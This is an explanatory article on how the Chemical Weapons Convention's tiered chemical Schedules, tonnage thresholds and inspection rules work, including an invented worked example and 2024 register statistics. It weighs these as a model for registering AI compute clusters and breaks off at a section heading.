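# Chemical Weapons Convention declaration thresholds as a model for tiered registration of AI computing facilities

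## What does the Chemical Weapons Convention require industry to declare, and why compare it with AI computing?

The Chemical Weapons Convention (the Convention), a treaty in force since 29 April 1997, bans chemical weapons and opens part of the civilian chemical industry to international inspection. Each member country, called a State Party, agrees never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any it owns. It must also report every year on factories that have no connection to weapons.

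The reports go to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague. Its Conference of all States Parties makes policy, a 41-member Executive Council with rotating membership acts as the executive, and a permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, processes the declarations and inspects the sites. The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference, lists only four countries outside the treaty: Israel, Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan. The same paper reports that by August 2025 States Parties had destroyed all 72,304 tons of their declared chemical weapons. The work of preventing new ones has no end date and includes inspecting ordinary factories.

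### A ban defined by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by purpose, because a list of forbidden poisons would go out of date as soon as a chemist made a new one. Under Article II, in the text that the OPCW publishes, any toxic chemical or precursor (a chemical that reacts at some stage in making a toxic one) counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Diplomats call this rule the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. According to the US government's commentary, the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the drafters deliberately made the definition broad enough to cover future toxic chemicals as well as known ones.

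Waterworks disinfect water with chlorine, and it is on none of the treaty's lists, but a cylinder of it is a chemical weapon if an army intends to release it over a trench.

The criterion leaves few gaps in the ban, but on its own it is nearly impossible to verify, because inspectors would have to infer intent from equipment, stocks and tonnages, which look much alike in a weapons programme and a legitimate business. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and dyes but is also a precursor of mustard gas. A government that wanted mustard gas could buy or make thiodiglycol under the cover of a dye works, so a ban that covered only military arsenals would miss the most likely route back to a weapon.

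*Article VI Activities Not Prohibited Under This Convention*, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, preserves states' right to make, trade and use toxic chemicals for permitted purposes. In exchange, states must submit certain chemicals and facilities to verification, which must avoid "undue intrusion" and not hamper economic development. How much verification a plant faces depends mainly on which of three lists, called Schedules, its products appear on.

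### The three Schedules and the fourth tier

The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* gives the criteria that states weigh when they consider adding a chemical. In shortened form, with a familiar example of each:

| List | Risk to the Convention | Civilian use | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | A history as a weapon, or high risk: a structure close to a listed agent, lethal or incapacitating toxicity, or a role as precursor in the final production stage | Little or none | Sarin, a nerve agent |
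| Schedule 2 | Significant risk: toxicity that could serve a weapon, or an important role in making Schedule 1 chemicals | Some, but no large commercial production | Thiodiglycol |
| Schedule 3 | A history as a weapon, toxicity that might serve one, or an important role in making chemicals on the other lists | Often large commercial production | Phosgene, a poison gas and a raw material for plastics |

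The wording of the criteria weakens from Schedule 1 to Schedule 3. Schedule 1 is for chemicals whose properties "would" enable use as a weapon, Schedule 2 for those whose properties "could", and Schedule 3 for those whose properties "might".

A chemical's place in the Schedules reflects a compromise between how dangerous it is and how much trouble it would be to monitor closely. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the negotiators also considered the possible harm to industry and whether verification was feasible. Phosgene, for example, caused most of the gas deaths of the First World War but is in the lowest of the three Schedules because industry makes it in bulk. A system for another technology modelled on the Schedules would carry over that compromise.

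A fourth tier, below the three Schedules, covers "other chemical production facilities" (OCPFs), which are plant sites that make more than a set tonnage of carbon compounds that are not on any Schedule. The drafters included them because such plants may be able to switch to making scheduled chemicals.

### Prohibited, declared, inspected

The Convention's prohibitions, declaration requirements and inspection rules differ in scope, though people often confuse them. The prohibition depends on purpose and can apply to any toxic chemical anywhere in a State Party. Whether a state must declare a civilian industrial site depends on which Schedule covers its chemicals and on the tonnage, regardless of intent. Only some declared sites are subject to routine inspection by the OPCW, often those above a second, higher threshold.

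So a phosgene plant that supplies a plastics factory is legal, must be declared if it makes enough, and may be inspected. A modest producer of an unlisted phosphorus compound may have to report but be too small for a routine inspection. The army's chlorine cylinder is illegal, but no industrial threshold would have revealed it. Whether someone appears on the register therefore doesn't indicate whether they are breaking the Convention.

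A firm above a threshold reports to its country's National Authority, the office that each State Party must designate for dealing with the OPCW. In Britain, for example, UKNA's *Annual anticipated electronic declaration for Schedule 3 Chemicals* (2025) guides firms through the form for declaring their plans for the coming year. Each government then sends a national declaration to the Technical Secretariat, which checks it and uses it to plan inspections.

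The legal duty to the OPCW thus rests on the state, and the Secretariat depends on each government to find its own factories. Any State Party that suspects another of hiding a factory can demand a challenge inspection at short notice. The target cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters majority of the Executive Council can stop the inspection. But the OPCW confirms that no State Party has ever requested one. In practice, inspectors know about civilian industry mostly from declarations.

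### Chips, clusters and two units

Developers train AI models on specialised processors, or AI chips. Nvidia's H100 is so common that analysts use it as a unit, expressing the capacity of mixed hardware in H100-equivalents. A compute cluster is a set of AI chips networked so that they can work on one task. A data centre is a building that houses computing hardware, and it may hold several clusters or none.

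Two units look almost identical and measure different things. FLOP counts arithmetic operations performed, for example over the whole training of a model. FLOP/s, which many authors write as FLOPS, is the rate at which hardware can perform them. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, mention 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for a cluster as typical figures in regulatory proposals. An H100 manages roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so the cluster in question would hold about 100,000 of them. At full speed it would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 100,000 seconds, or 28 hours. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could perform the same training in about 116 days. (Real runs take longer, since chips rarely work at their peak rate.)

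A threshold in FLOP therefore applies to a computing job, and an operator with modest hardware can cross it by running the job for long enough. A threshold in FLOP/s applies to a facility, which can exceed it before anyone has trained a model there. Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention similarly defines production capacity, the amount a plant could make in a year, separately from production, and the tonnage thresholds for industry mostly apply to what plants actually make. Existing compute rules include thresholds in both FLOP and FLOP/s.

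A compute register would be an official list of facilities or clusters above a set size, with facts their operators must report. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and divides enforcement into three jobs: keeping monitored facilities within the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding undisclosed capacity. Declarations at the start of an agreement would cover most existing chips, so the search for hidden ones could focus on the rest. Seven of the eight proposals include a registry of chip locations.

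The search would currently have a lot to cover. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million and traced 15.7 million of them to an owner. Epoch AI located far fewer. Its catalogue of data centres, which covers only large facilities visible in public sources, accounted for 15% of the stock.

A register could also serve the more modest purpose of recording planned training runs. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes a scheme in which developers would notify a government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and companies that rent out computing power would check the notification before granting access. The scheme would initially cover only large training runs, to avoid burdening smaller organisations.

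### Who proposed the comparison, and on what grounds

This literature usually takes nuclear arms control as its model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of the field, discusses the nuclear inspectorate at length but gives the OPCW only a short paragraph, which identifies the Schedules and the inspections as the parts worth borrowing. Work on the chemical case has mostly focused on inspection. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposed visits to declared data centres, with challenge inspections modelled on the OPCW's, and *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) used the OPCW as one of its case studies.

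Al Ramiah and colleagues make a fuller case for the Convention as a model. They want a system that could halt the training of dangerously powerful models, and they propose mandatory declarations of data centres to a body like the OPCW. Their main reason is that chemical precursors, equipment and plants have legitimate civilian uses, as does the hardware that trains AI models. They add that the Convention regulates precursors before they are made into weapons, much as a compute regime would regulate chips before any model existed.

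The other reason for the comparison is that both chemicals and computing power can be counted, although advocates of compute thresholds seldom cite chemicals as the precedent. Al Ramiah and colleagues favour these thresholds partly because compute is quantifiable. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the same property, along with the physical bulk of large clusters and the small number of firms that own them, without drawing on the Convention. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* uses it to compare chips with nuclear material. The same reasoning extends easily to chemicals, which can be measured in tonnes. The count is harder to interpret for computing, however, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given capability requires.

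Critics also cite dual use. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) objects that sarin has no civilian use, whereas one cluster can train both medical models and cyberweapons. AI inspectors would therefore have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, while chemical inspectors check whether a substance is present. The point is fair, but sarin is the Convention's easiest case. A cluster is much more like a phosgene plant, or like one of the thousands of OCPFs the Convention has had to deal with that make nothing on any list. The paper still proposes a new inspectorate modelled institutionally on the OPCW, especially in its dealings with industry. The inspectorate would rely mainly on continuous remote monitoring, with routine visits for "top-tier facilities", though the paper does not define the tiers.

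Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that a large training cluster is easy for a monitor to spot, but that the same machines may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Facts that would prove compliance, such as chip inventories and how heavily the chips are used, could also show a rival how fast a country can mobilise its computing power. Chemical firms worry about trade secrets, but declarations about AI computing could expose state secrets as well, which is a reason to ask most sites for few facts.

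Some AI proposals borrow from parts of the Convention that give little help with designing tiers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the 97 chemical weapons production facilities that states have declared. The owners had to destroy or convert every one, so nobody needed to sort the harmless from the dangerous. Challenge inspections are also a doubtful model. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include them, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) acknowledges that none has taken place under the Convention. If states proved as reluctant to accuse each other over data centres, verification would have to rely mostly on the routine register.

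Tiers are necessary in both fields because inspectors cannot visit every site, a further similarity that Al Ramiah and colleagues' account of the Convention omits. The OPCW counts 4,891 industry inspections from 1997 to August 2025, or about 170 a year worldwide. A compute inspectorate would face the same limit as soon as its threshold dropped below the largest sites, since smaller facilities are more numerous and harder to tell from ordinary buildings.

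*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes limiting data-centre inspections to the largest clusters, citing trade secrets. This keeps the list of inspected sites short, and it works as long as size is a good guide to danger. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention considered risk as well as size. They set lower thresholds for riskier chemicals and added a broad bottom tier in case the lists had missed something. That tier now accounts for most of the register's entries. Designers of a compute register also need to set tiers that cover the facilities that matter without bringing in too many that do not.

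## How do the declaration and inspection thresholds vary with the risk of the chemical?

The thresholds in the Chemical Weapons Convention range from 100 grams a year for Schedule 1 chemicals to 200 tonnes a year for chemicals not on any schedule. Parts VI to IX of its Verification Annex set the figures, one part for each tier. Most tiers have two thresholds. A state must report any site above the declaration threshold, and sites above the inspection threshold (which OPCW papers call the verification threshold) are open to routine inspection. The rules on what to count, over which years and in which buildings, matter nearly as much as the figures.

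### Schedule 1

The Convention caps the total quantity only of Schedule 1 chemicals, such as sarin. According to *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VI*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, a State Party may hold at most 1 tonne of them in total at any time and acquire at most 1 tonne a year. It may use them only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and protective work such as testing gas masks.

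A country that makes these chemicals must normally do so at one approved plant, the "single small-scale facility". Part VI limits both the plant's equipment and its output. No reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres, the combined volume of vessels larger than 5 litres may not exceed 500 litres, and the production lines must not be set up to run continuously. According to the commentary on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, these limits make it hard to use the plant for large-scale production. They are also easy to check, since an inspector can see a vessel's size but has to reconstruct last year's output from records.

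Other facilities may make up to 10 kg a year each. A country may have one such facility for protective purposes and any number for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals.

A laboratory that makes less than 100 g a year for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals has nothing to declare and receives no routine inspections. Protective work has no such exemption. The US commentary gives a practical reason for leaving these laboratories out, which is that routine checks on such small amounts would not be feasible. Another country could still demand a challenge inspection. (Part VI exempts laboratories below 100 g and regulates facilities above 100 g. Neither paragraph covers exactly 100 g.)

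All other Schedule 1 facilities must be declared and are open to inspection. The state must describe a new facility in detail at least 180 days before it opens, then report every year on the past year's work and the coming year's plans. Inspectors may visit and install monitoring instruments. *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the UK National Authority's guide for firms, says that these inspections have no time limit and that British Schedule 1 sites are inspected every two to three years on average.

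### Schedule 2

In the OPCW's text of the treaty, part A of Schedule 2 lists three toxic chemicals and part B lists precursors such as thiodiglycol. An asterisk marks one of the toxic chemicals, BZ, for stricter thresholds. BZ is an incapacitating agent that has been stockpiled as a weapon but is also used to make medicines.

*Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VII* requires a state to declare a plant site if a plant there handled more than 1 kg of BZ, 100 kg of another part A chemical or 1 tonne of a part B precursor. The inspection thresholds are ten times higher, at 10 kg, 1 tonne and 10 tonnes.

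"Handled" here means produced, processed or consumed. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2013, revised 2022) explains that production makes the chemical by a reaction, processing changes it only physically, for example by purifying or diluting it, and consumption turns it into another chemical. A dye works that buys thiodiglycol and consumes it therefore has the same duties as the plant that made it. A chemical that forms and is consumed within a continuous process also counts if it is stable enough for the operator to have drawn it off. Firms that only trade or repackage Schedule 2 chemicals do not have to declare them.

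A site is declarable if it crossed the threshold in any of the previous three calendar years or expects to cross it in the next one. A plant that makes a precursor in occasional batches therefore stays on the register between batches. When a state joins the convention, it must also declare every plant site that has made any quantity of a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemical for weapons since 1 January 1946.

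### Schedule 3

The rules for Schedule 3 are looser in several ways. *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VIII* requires a declaration only if a plant made more than 30 tonnes of one chemical in the previous year or expects to in the next. A plant can be inspected if the amount is above 200 tonnes.

For Schedule 3 chemicals, only production counts, so a factory that buys 5,000 tonnes of one and uses all of it has nothing to declare under this tier. The US commentary justifies leaving out processing and consumption on the grounds that they pose less risk, that these chemicals have many uses, and that checking them all would take much more work.

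### Unlisted chemicals

The bottom tier covers discrete organic chemicals (DOCs), which are, roughly, identifiable carbon compounds. *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part IX* requires a site to be declared if it made more than 200 tonnes of unlisted DOCs in total during the previous year, or if one of its plants made more than 30 tonnes of a single PSF chemical. PSF chemicals are unlisted DOCs that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, elements found in nerve agents and mustard gas.

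A site declared under the 200-tonne threshold is immediately open to inspection, because the inspection threshold is the same. A site declared only for its PSF chemicals becomes open to inspection when one of its plants makes more than 200 tonnes of a single PSF chemical. Production planned for the coming year doesn't count in this tier, so the OPCW learns of a new plant only after it has started producing.

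| Tier | Activity counted | Years counted | Summed by | Declaration threshold (per year) | Inspection threshold (per year) | Type of inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, single small-scale facility | Production, under the 1-tonne national ceiling | Previous and next, plus notice before opening | Facility | Any amount | Any amount | Systematic, with on-site instruments |
| Schedule 1, other facilities | Production, up to 10 kg | Previous and next, plus notice before opening | Facility | 100 g, or any amount for protective work | Same as for declaration | Systematic, with on-site instruments |
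| Schedule 2, BZ | Production, processing, consumption | Previous three and next | Plant | 1 kg | 10 kg | Initial visit, then repeats according to risk; up to 96 hours, at 48 hours' notice |
| Schedule 2, rest of part A | Production, processing, consumption | Previous three and next | Plant | 100 kg | 1 tonne | As for BZ |
| Schedule 2, part B | Production, processing, consumption | Previous three and next | Plant | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | As for BZ |
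| Schedule 3 | Production | Previous and next | Plant for declaration, site for inspection | 30 tonnes of one chemical | 200 tonnes in aggregate | Weighted random selection; up to 24 hours, at 120 hours' notice |
| Unlisted DOCs | Production by synthesis | Previous | Site | 200 tonnes in total | 200 tonnes in total | As for Schedule 3 |
| PSF chemicals | Production by synthesis | Previous | Plant | 30 tonnes of one chemical | 200 tonnes of one chemical | As for Schedule 3 |

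### Why the figures differ so much

The highest declaration threshold, 200 tonnes, is two million times the lowest, 100 g. Schedule 1 accounts for a good part of that range because its chemicals have almost no civilian market. Excluding Schedule 1, declaration thresholds range from 1 kg to 200 tonnes, a factor of 200,000, and inspection thresholds range from 10 kg to 200 tonnes, a factor of 20,000.

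The weapons risk falls and the normal volume of trade rises from one tier to the next, and the US commentary cites both as reasons for loosening the rules. A 30-tonne threshold for BZ would probably apply to no one, while a 1 kg threshold for Schedule 3 would cover producers whose output is tiny compared with the thousands of tonnes a large plant makes. The most dangerous chemicals are mostly ones that industry hardly uses, so a single scale can follow both risk and volume. The threshold follows volume where the two conflict, as with phosgene.

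The annex gives no derivation for any of these figures. They are round numbers and look more like the result of bargaining than of a calculation of how much of each chemical an army would need.

Declarations also require less detail as the risk of the chemical falls. For each Schedule 2 chemical, a state reports the plant's production capacity, the quantities handled and what they were for. For Schedule 3, it gives only a quantity band, such as 30 to 200 tonnes or 200 to 1,000 tonnes. For unlisted DOCs, it need not name the chemicals, and the lowest band is "under 1,000 tonnes".

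### Sites that are known but not visited

The OPCW knows about sites that fall between the two thresholds but doesn't routinely inspect them. The inspection threshold is ten times the declaration threshold for Schedule 2 chemicals and just under seven times for Schedule 3. According to the US commentary, the drafters wanted as much information as possible about Schedule 2 plants, but thought it impractical to verify small amounts, which also pose less risk.

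This makes it possible to monitor many plants with little effort. A precursor plant that makes 4 tonnes a year files the same Schedule 2 forms as one that makes 40. If it grows, the Technical Secretariat already has its address, its operator and its earlier figures. But international inspectors don't routinely check the smaller plant's declaration, so its quality depends on the firm and its government, and some governments do more than others. According to the UK guide, the National Authority makes a preliminary visit to every newly declared Schedule 2 site above the declaration threshold, including those too small for routine OPCW inspection.

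States must also report national totals, which partly cover sites below the declaration threshold. For these totals, the OPCW handbook applies the Schedule 2 declaration thresholds to each activity across the whole country. If ten plants each consume 500 kg of a precursor, none is large enough to declare, but the state must include their combined 5 tonnes in its national total. It can do so only if it collects data from firms below the threshold, and under the guidelines each state decides how to collect it.

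Except for some PSF producers, every site declared for unlisted DOCs is open to inspection as soon as it must be declared, so the inspection threshold rules out almost no candidates.

### Mixtures

Industry often handles chemicals in mixtures, so the Convention needs a rule for how dilute a chemical must be before it no longer has to be declared. Part VII and Part VIII generally exempt mixtures with a low concentration of a scheduled chemical, unless its total weight and the ease of recovering it pose a risk. They leave the definition of "low" to the Conference of States Parties. According to the OPCW handbook, the Conference set the limit for Schedule 3 chemicals and Schedule 2 precursors in 2000, but didn't set one for the toxic chemicals in Schedule 2 until 2009, twelve years after the treaty took effect.

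The limits are as follows:

| Chemical | Concentration by weight | Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, part A (including BZ) | 1% or less | None |
| Schedule 2, part A (including BZ) | Between 1% and 10% | None if the annual amount is below the inspection threshold |
| Schedule 2, part B, and Schedule 3 | 30% or less | None |
| Unlisted DOCs, including PSF chemicals | Any | No exemption for mixtures |

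Above the limit, only the chemical itself counts towards the tonnage. In an example from the handbook, a plant that uses 12 tonnes of a 65% solution reports 7.80 tonnes.

These percentages can matter more than the tonnages. A factory that uses 1,000 tonnes of a 30% solution of a part B precursor is handling 300 tonnes of the precursor, thirty times the inspection threshold, and has nothing to declare. A factory that uses 3.3 tonnes of a 31% solution has to declare it, even though it is handling just over 1 tonne of the precursor, about 1/300 as much.

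The exemption spares many businesses that buy dilute products from having to declare them, and a chemical is generally less useful to a weapons maker if it has to be extracted first. But a single percentage is a crude measure of how hard extraction would be, since that also depends on what else is in the mixture. A producer can't avoid declaration by diluting its product, because the chemical counts when the plant makes it and the OPCW treats dilution as processing, but its customers can avoid it by buying the weaker version.

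Trade has a different limit. Since 2000, States Parties have been barred from supplying Schedule 2 chemicals to countries outside the Convention. For part B precursors, the ban exempts only products containing up to 10% of the chemical and packaged consumer goods. A factory can therefore use a drum of 20% thiodiglycol solution without declaring it, but may not export it to Egypt, which is outside the Convention.

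### Plants and plant sites

Many of the thresholds apply to each plant separately, so where one plant ends and the next begins can affect whether a threshold is met. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification* defines a plant site as one or more plants in one place under one operational control, and a plant as a relatively self-contained area, structure or building. A plant contains one or more units, which are sets of equipment. According to the OPCW handbook, a building with several equipment set-ups is generally one plant with several units, and several connected buildings can form a single plant. The handbook lists confusion on this point among the most common problems in declaring unlisted chemicals.

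Counting production by plant favours a firm that spreads it across several plants. Two plants at one site that each make 900 kg of a Schedule 2 precursor are both below the declaration threshold, although the site makes 1.8 tonnes. The Convention removes this advantage for unlisted discrete organic chemicals and for inspections of Schedule 3 sites by counting production across the whole site.

The Schedule 3 wording is awkward, and national guides paraphrase it differently. India's National Authority (NACWC) tells firms in its *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms* that a facility may face inspection if it makes more than 200 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals. On that reading, a site with three plants that each make 80 tonnes of a different Schedule 3 chemical would be open to inspection. The UK guide is less clear because it refers to what "one or more plants" produced.

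Under the handbook's rule for unlisted DOCs, a site's total can depend on the layout of its buildings. If one plant carries out all the steps, only the final product counts, but if one plant makes an intermediate (a substance produced on the way to the final product) and another plant on the site turns it into the product, both quantities count.

PSF chemicals also count towards the total because they are DOCs, though some firms have left them out by mistake. The separate 200-tonne inspection threshold for PSF plants therefore rarely makes additional sites subject to inspection. A plant that makes more than 200 tonnes of one PSF chemical is nearly always on a site that has already passed 200 tonnes in total.

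The rule for hydrocarbons and explosives creates the sharpest jump in what a site must count. Part IX exempts sites that make only these products. The exemption applies only to whole sites, so once a petrochemical works starts to synthesise even a few tonnes of another DOC, all its hydrocarbon production counts towards the 200-tonne threshold.

### A worked example

Millbrook is an invented factory with three buildings, each a separate plant. All its products are pure, and it expects to make the same amounts next year. One plant makes a pesticide ingredient, an unlisted phosphorus compound, from 150 tonnes of an unlisted organic intermediate in the same building.

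| Product | Tier | Output last year | Nearest threshold | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thiodiglycol | Schedule 2, part B | 9.6 tonnes | 10 tonnes, inspection | Declare |
| Triethanolamine | Schedule 3 | 29 tonnes | 30 tonnes, declaration | None |
| Pesticide ingredient | PSF chemical | 190 tonnes | 200 tonnes, inspection | Declare |

Millbrook appears on the register twice, once for the thiodiglycol and once for the pesticide ingredient, but is not subject to routine inspection. Its total for unlisted DOCs is 190 tonnes, because the intermediate doesn't count and the two scheduled chemicals belong to other tiers.

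If an ink maker orders a little more thiodiglycol and Millbrook's output rises from 9.6 to 10.4 tonnes, the site becomes liable to Schedule 2 inspections of up to four days. If the order arrives after the annual forecast has gone in, the government must notify the OPCW at least five days before the extra production begins. Even if output fell back to 9.6 tonnes the following year, Millbrook would remain liable to inspection for three years, because the rule covers output in each of the previous three years.

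If Millbrook instead makes the 10.4 tonnes in two self-contained plants, at 5.2 tonnes each, it must declare both because each makes more than 1 tonne. But the site is not subject to routine inspection, because neither plant makes more than 10 tonnes. If the two production lines were side by side in one building, they would generally count as a single plant under the handbook's advice, and the site would be subject to routine inspection.

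If the plant made two more tonnes of triethanolamine, its output would reach 31 tonnes and it would also have to submit a Schedule 3 declaration, which would give the quantity only as "30 to 200 tonnes". It would have to declare a plan to make 31 tonnes too, even if it ended the year at 29. Its output would still be far below the Schedule 3 threshold for inspection.

The pesticide ingredient shows that a change in layout can open a site to inspection even when output stays the same. Millbrook moves the first step of the process into a new, self-contained building. The 150 tonnes of intermediate now count alongside the 190 tonnes of product, for a site total of 340 tonnes. This is above the 200-tonne limit, so the OPCW may select Millbrook for an inspection of up to 24 hours. Splitting the final step between two plants would not change this, because the limit applies to the whole site.

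Whether Millbrook's customers must declare depends on the concentration of the solution they use. An ink maker that blends 4 tonnes of a 35% thiodiglycol solution into its products over a year has processed 1.4 tonnes of the chemical and must declare it. A competitor that gets the same 1.4 tonnes from about 4.7 tonnes of a 30% solution does not have to.

Finally, suppose demand for the pesticide collapses and Millbrook's output falls to 25 tonnes, below the threshold for the bottom tier. If the National Authority leaves the site out of its annual update, the Secretariat assumes that nothing has changed and may still send inspectors. According to the OPCW handbook, missing updates of this kind led to a significant number of unnecessary inspections. In 2008 the Secretariat recommended that states replace their whole list every year, and states now renew about 99% of entries annually.

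## Why are plants that make unlisted chemicals declared, and why do they fill most of the register?

Plants that make unlisted chemicals must be declared out of concern that some have the equipment and staff to produce a nerve agent or one of its precursors. A plant in this bottom tier, called an OCPF, may never have handled a scheduled chemical, unlike a phosgene works, which has to report because it makes phosgene. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999), a set of draft rules for American firms, describes the tier's purpose in terms of this concern about what the plants could produce.

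The main worry is plants that can switch between products. A pesticide maker often works in batches, cleaning the reactor after one product and making another in it the next month. Many pesticides are phosphorus compounds, as nerve agents are, and making either usually requires corrosion-resistant vessels and experience with toxic materials. A list of capable plants might lead inspectors to such a firm even if it had only ever made legal, unlisted products, which a list of dangerous substances would never do.

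The fourth tier is the part of the Convention most like a compute register. Such a register would also list facilities for what they could do, because a cluster produces nothing until someone runs a job on it.

### Listing first, inspecting later

The negotiators, who finished the treaty in 1992, disagreed about whether to cover plants that make unlisted chemicals. According to the commentary on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, some governments wanted routine inspections of every plant capable of making chemicals for weapons, because the prospect of a visit would deter secret production. Others wanted no routine verification of these plants, because they expected it to hurt their chemical industries and thought it would be difficult to identify which plants had that capability.

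The commentary doesn't name the governments on either side, but it does report that a related dispute over how to choose sites for inspection set Western countries against developing ones. The same split may have formed over the tier itself, but that is a guess.

The compromise separated listing from inspection. States had to declare the larger plants as soon as they joined, so that any government that wanted a challenge inspection would know where to find them. Routine inspections would not start until the treaty's fourth year, which began in April 2000. According to the US commentary, the delay was meant to give governments time to complete their lists and to let inspectors spend the first years on plants that posed more risk.

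The negotiators also set a default in case states could not agree later. Inspections would start automatically unless the Conference of States Parties voted in the third year to stop them. Opponents of inspections therefore had to win a decision at the Conference, and they failed to do so.

Other provisions reflect the same unease. Many countries feared that an incomplete list of plants would put them in breach of the treaty, so Part IX of the Verification Annex lets a government ask the Technical Secretariat for help in compiling its list. The negotiators also scheduled a review of the whole tier at a special session of the Conference, to be held by the end of the treaty's sixth year in force.

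OCPFs also have more protection during an inspection. The inspectors' particular aim is to check that no Schedule 1 chemical is present without good reason. The annex guarantees them access to certain areas at Schedule 2 and 3 plants but not at OCPFs, where the host government negotiates access even to the declared plants. If another country demands a challenge inspection of an OCPF, the host can dispute the boundary of the area to be searched, as it could at an undeclared site. At other declared facilities, the declared boundary normally stands.

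### Which chemistry counts

The drafters used the elements in a product as a rough guide to whether its maker could produce chemical weapons. Phosphorus, sulfur and fluorine recur in the best-known ones. Sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, the nerve agent VX contains phosphorus and sulfur, and mustard gas contains sulfur. A firm that works with these elements every day is more likely to have suitable equipment and experience. PSF plants therefore have a lower declaration threshold, and states must give a production band for each plant instead of one for the whole site.

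The guide has gaps. Nitrogen mustards, which are on Schedule 1, contain none of the three elements, and neither does BZ.

Sites that make only hydrocarbons or only explosives are exempt because, according to the US commentary, they are unlikely to be suitable for making chemical weapons. The drafters had in mind petrochemical works and factories for conventional munitions and rocket fuel. Hydrocarbons contain only carbon and hydrogen. Most plants that make them in bulk are large, run continuously and are built around one process, so converting one to make sarin would amount to building a new plant.

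The definition of a DOC also excludes the oxides and sulfides of carbon and the metal carbonates, so a producer of carbon dioxide or chalk has nothing to declare. The Bureau of Export Administration proposed exempting polymers (the long-chain molecules in plastics), certain synthetic mixtures, and by-products that go straight into a waste stream as well.

All these exclusions depend on what a plant makes, although the drafters cared about what it could make. They had little choice, because a government can look up a plant's product far more easily than it can judge what else its reactors could make. The exemption for hydrocarbons doesn't cover methanol, which contains oxygen as well as carbon and hydrogen. A methanol plant therefore belongs in the tier, even if it would be of little use to a weapons maker.

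### The register at the end of 2024

The OPCW (2025) counted 5,502 declarable facilities in its annual report for 2024, of which 4,617 were OCPFs. The last column of the table shows the number of inspectable sites divided by the number of inspections that year.

| Tier | Declarable | Open to routine inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Share of inspectable sites | Average wait at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
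| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 18% | 5.5 years |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 3% | 37 years |
| OCPF | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 3% | 32 years |
| All | 5,502 | 5,072 | 200 | 4% | 25 years |

OCPFs made up 84% of the register and 88% of the sites open to inspection. (The number of separate locations is probably a little lower than 5,502, because a site can appear in more than one tier.)

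The fourth tier dominates the register mostly because it covers so many chemicals and has a low threshold. A site enters the other tiers only if it works with a chemical from a fairly short list, but it can enter the fourth by making 200 tonnes a year of almost any organic compounds, of which there are millions. Two hundred tonnes is a small amount for the chemical industry, and a site that makes 550 kg a day will exceed it.

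OCPFs are also the most widespread type of declared facility. All 80 countries that declared any industrial facility had at least one OCPF, while only 37 had a Schedule 2 site and 35 a Schedule 3 site. Even so, inspectable OCPFs are concentrated in two regional groups. According to the OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023), the Asian group had 59% of them and the group of Western European and other states had 31%.

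Britain has the same pattern on a smaller scale. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), 66 British organisations declared unlisted organic chemicals in 2025. Nine declared Schedule 2 chemicals, one declared Schedule 1 chemicals and none declared Schedule 3 chemicals. The number of organisations declaring unlisted chemicals has fallen by more than half since its peak of 153 in 1998, but these organisations still file most of the country's site declarations.

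The average wait for an OCPF inspection would be 26 years rather than 32 if the Secretariat carried out 169 a year, the number it had planned for 2020. The wait also differs greatly between countries. The OPCW found in 2022 that three-quarters of the countries with inspectable sites had few or no uninspected OCPFs left, whereas four or five would still have many after several more years. The Convention limits each country to 20 Schedule 3 and OCPF inspections a year combined, so in a country with 1,000 such sites, inspectors would need at least 50 years to visit each one once.

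OCPFs are the tier with the lowest presumed risk, but in 2024 they accounted for 1,141 of the 2,223 inspector days that the OPCW spent on industry, or 51%. Each OCPF visit used about 8 inspector days, compared with 18 for a Schedule 2 site. Despite this share of the effort, inspectors still hardly ever visit a typical OCPF.

### Why most of these sites matter little

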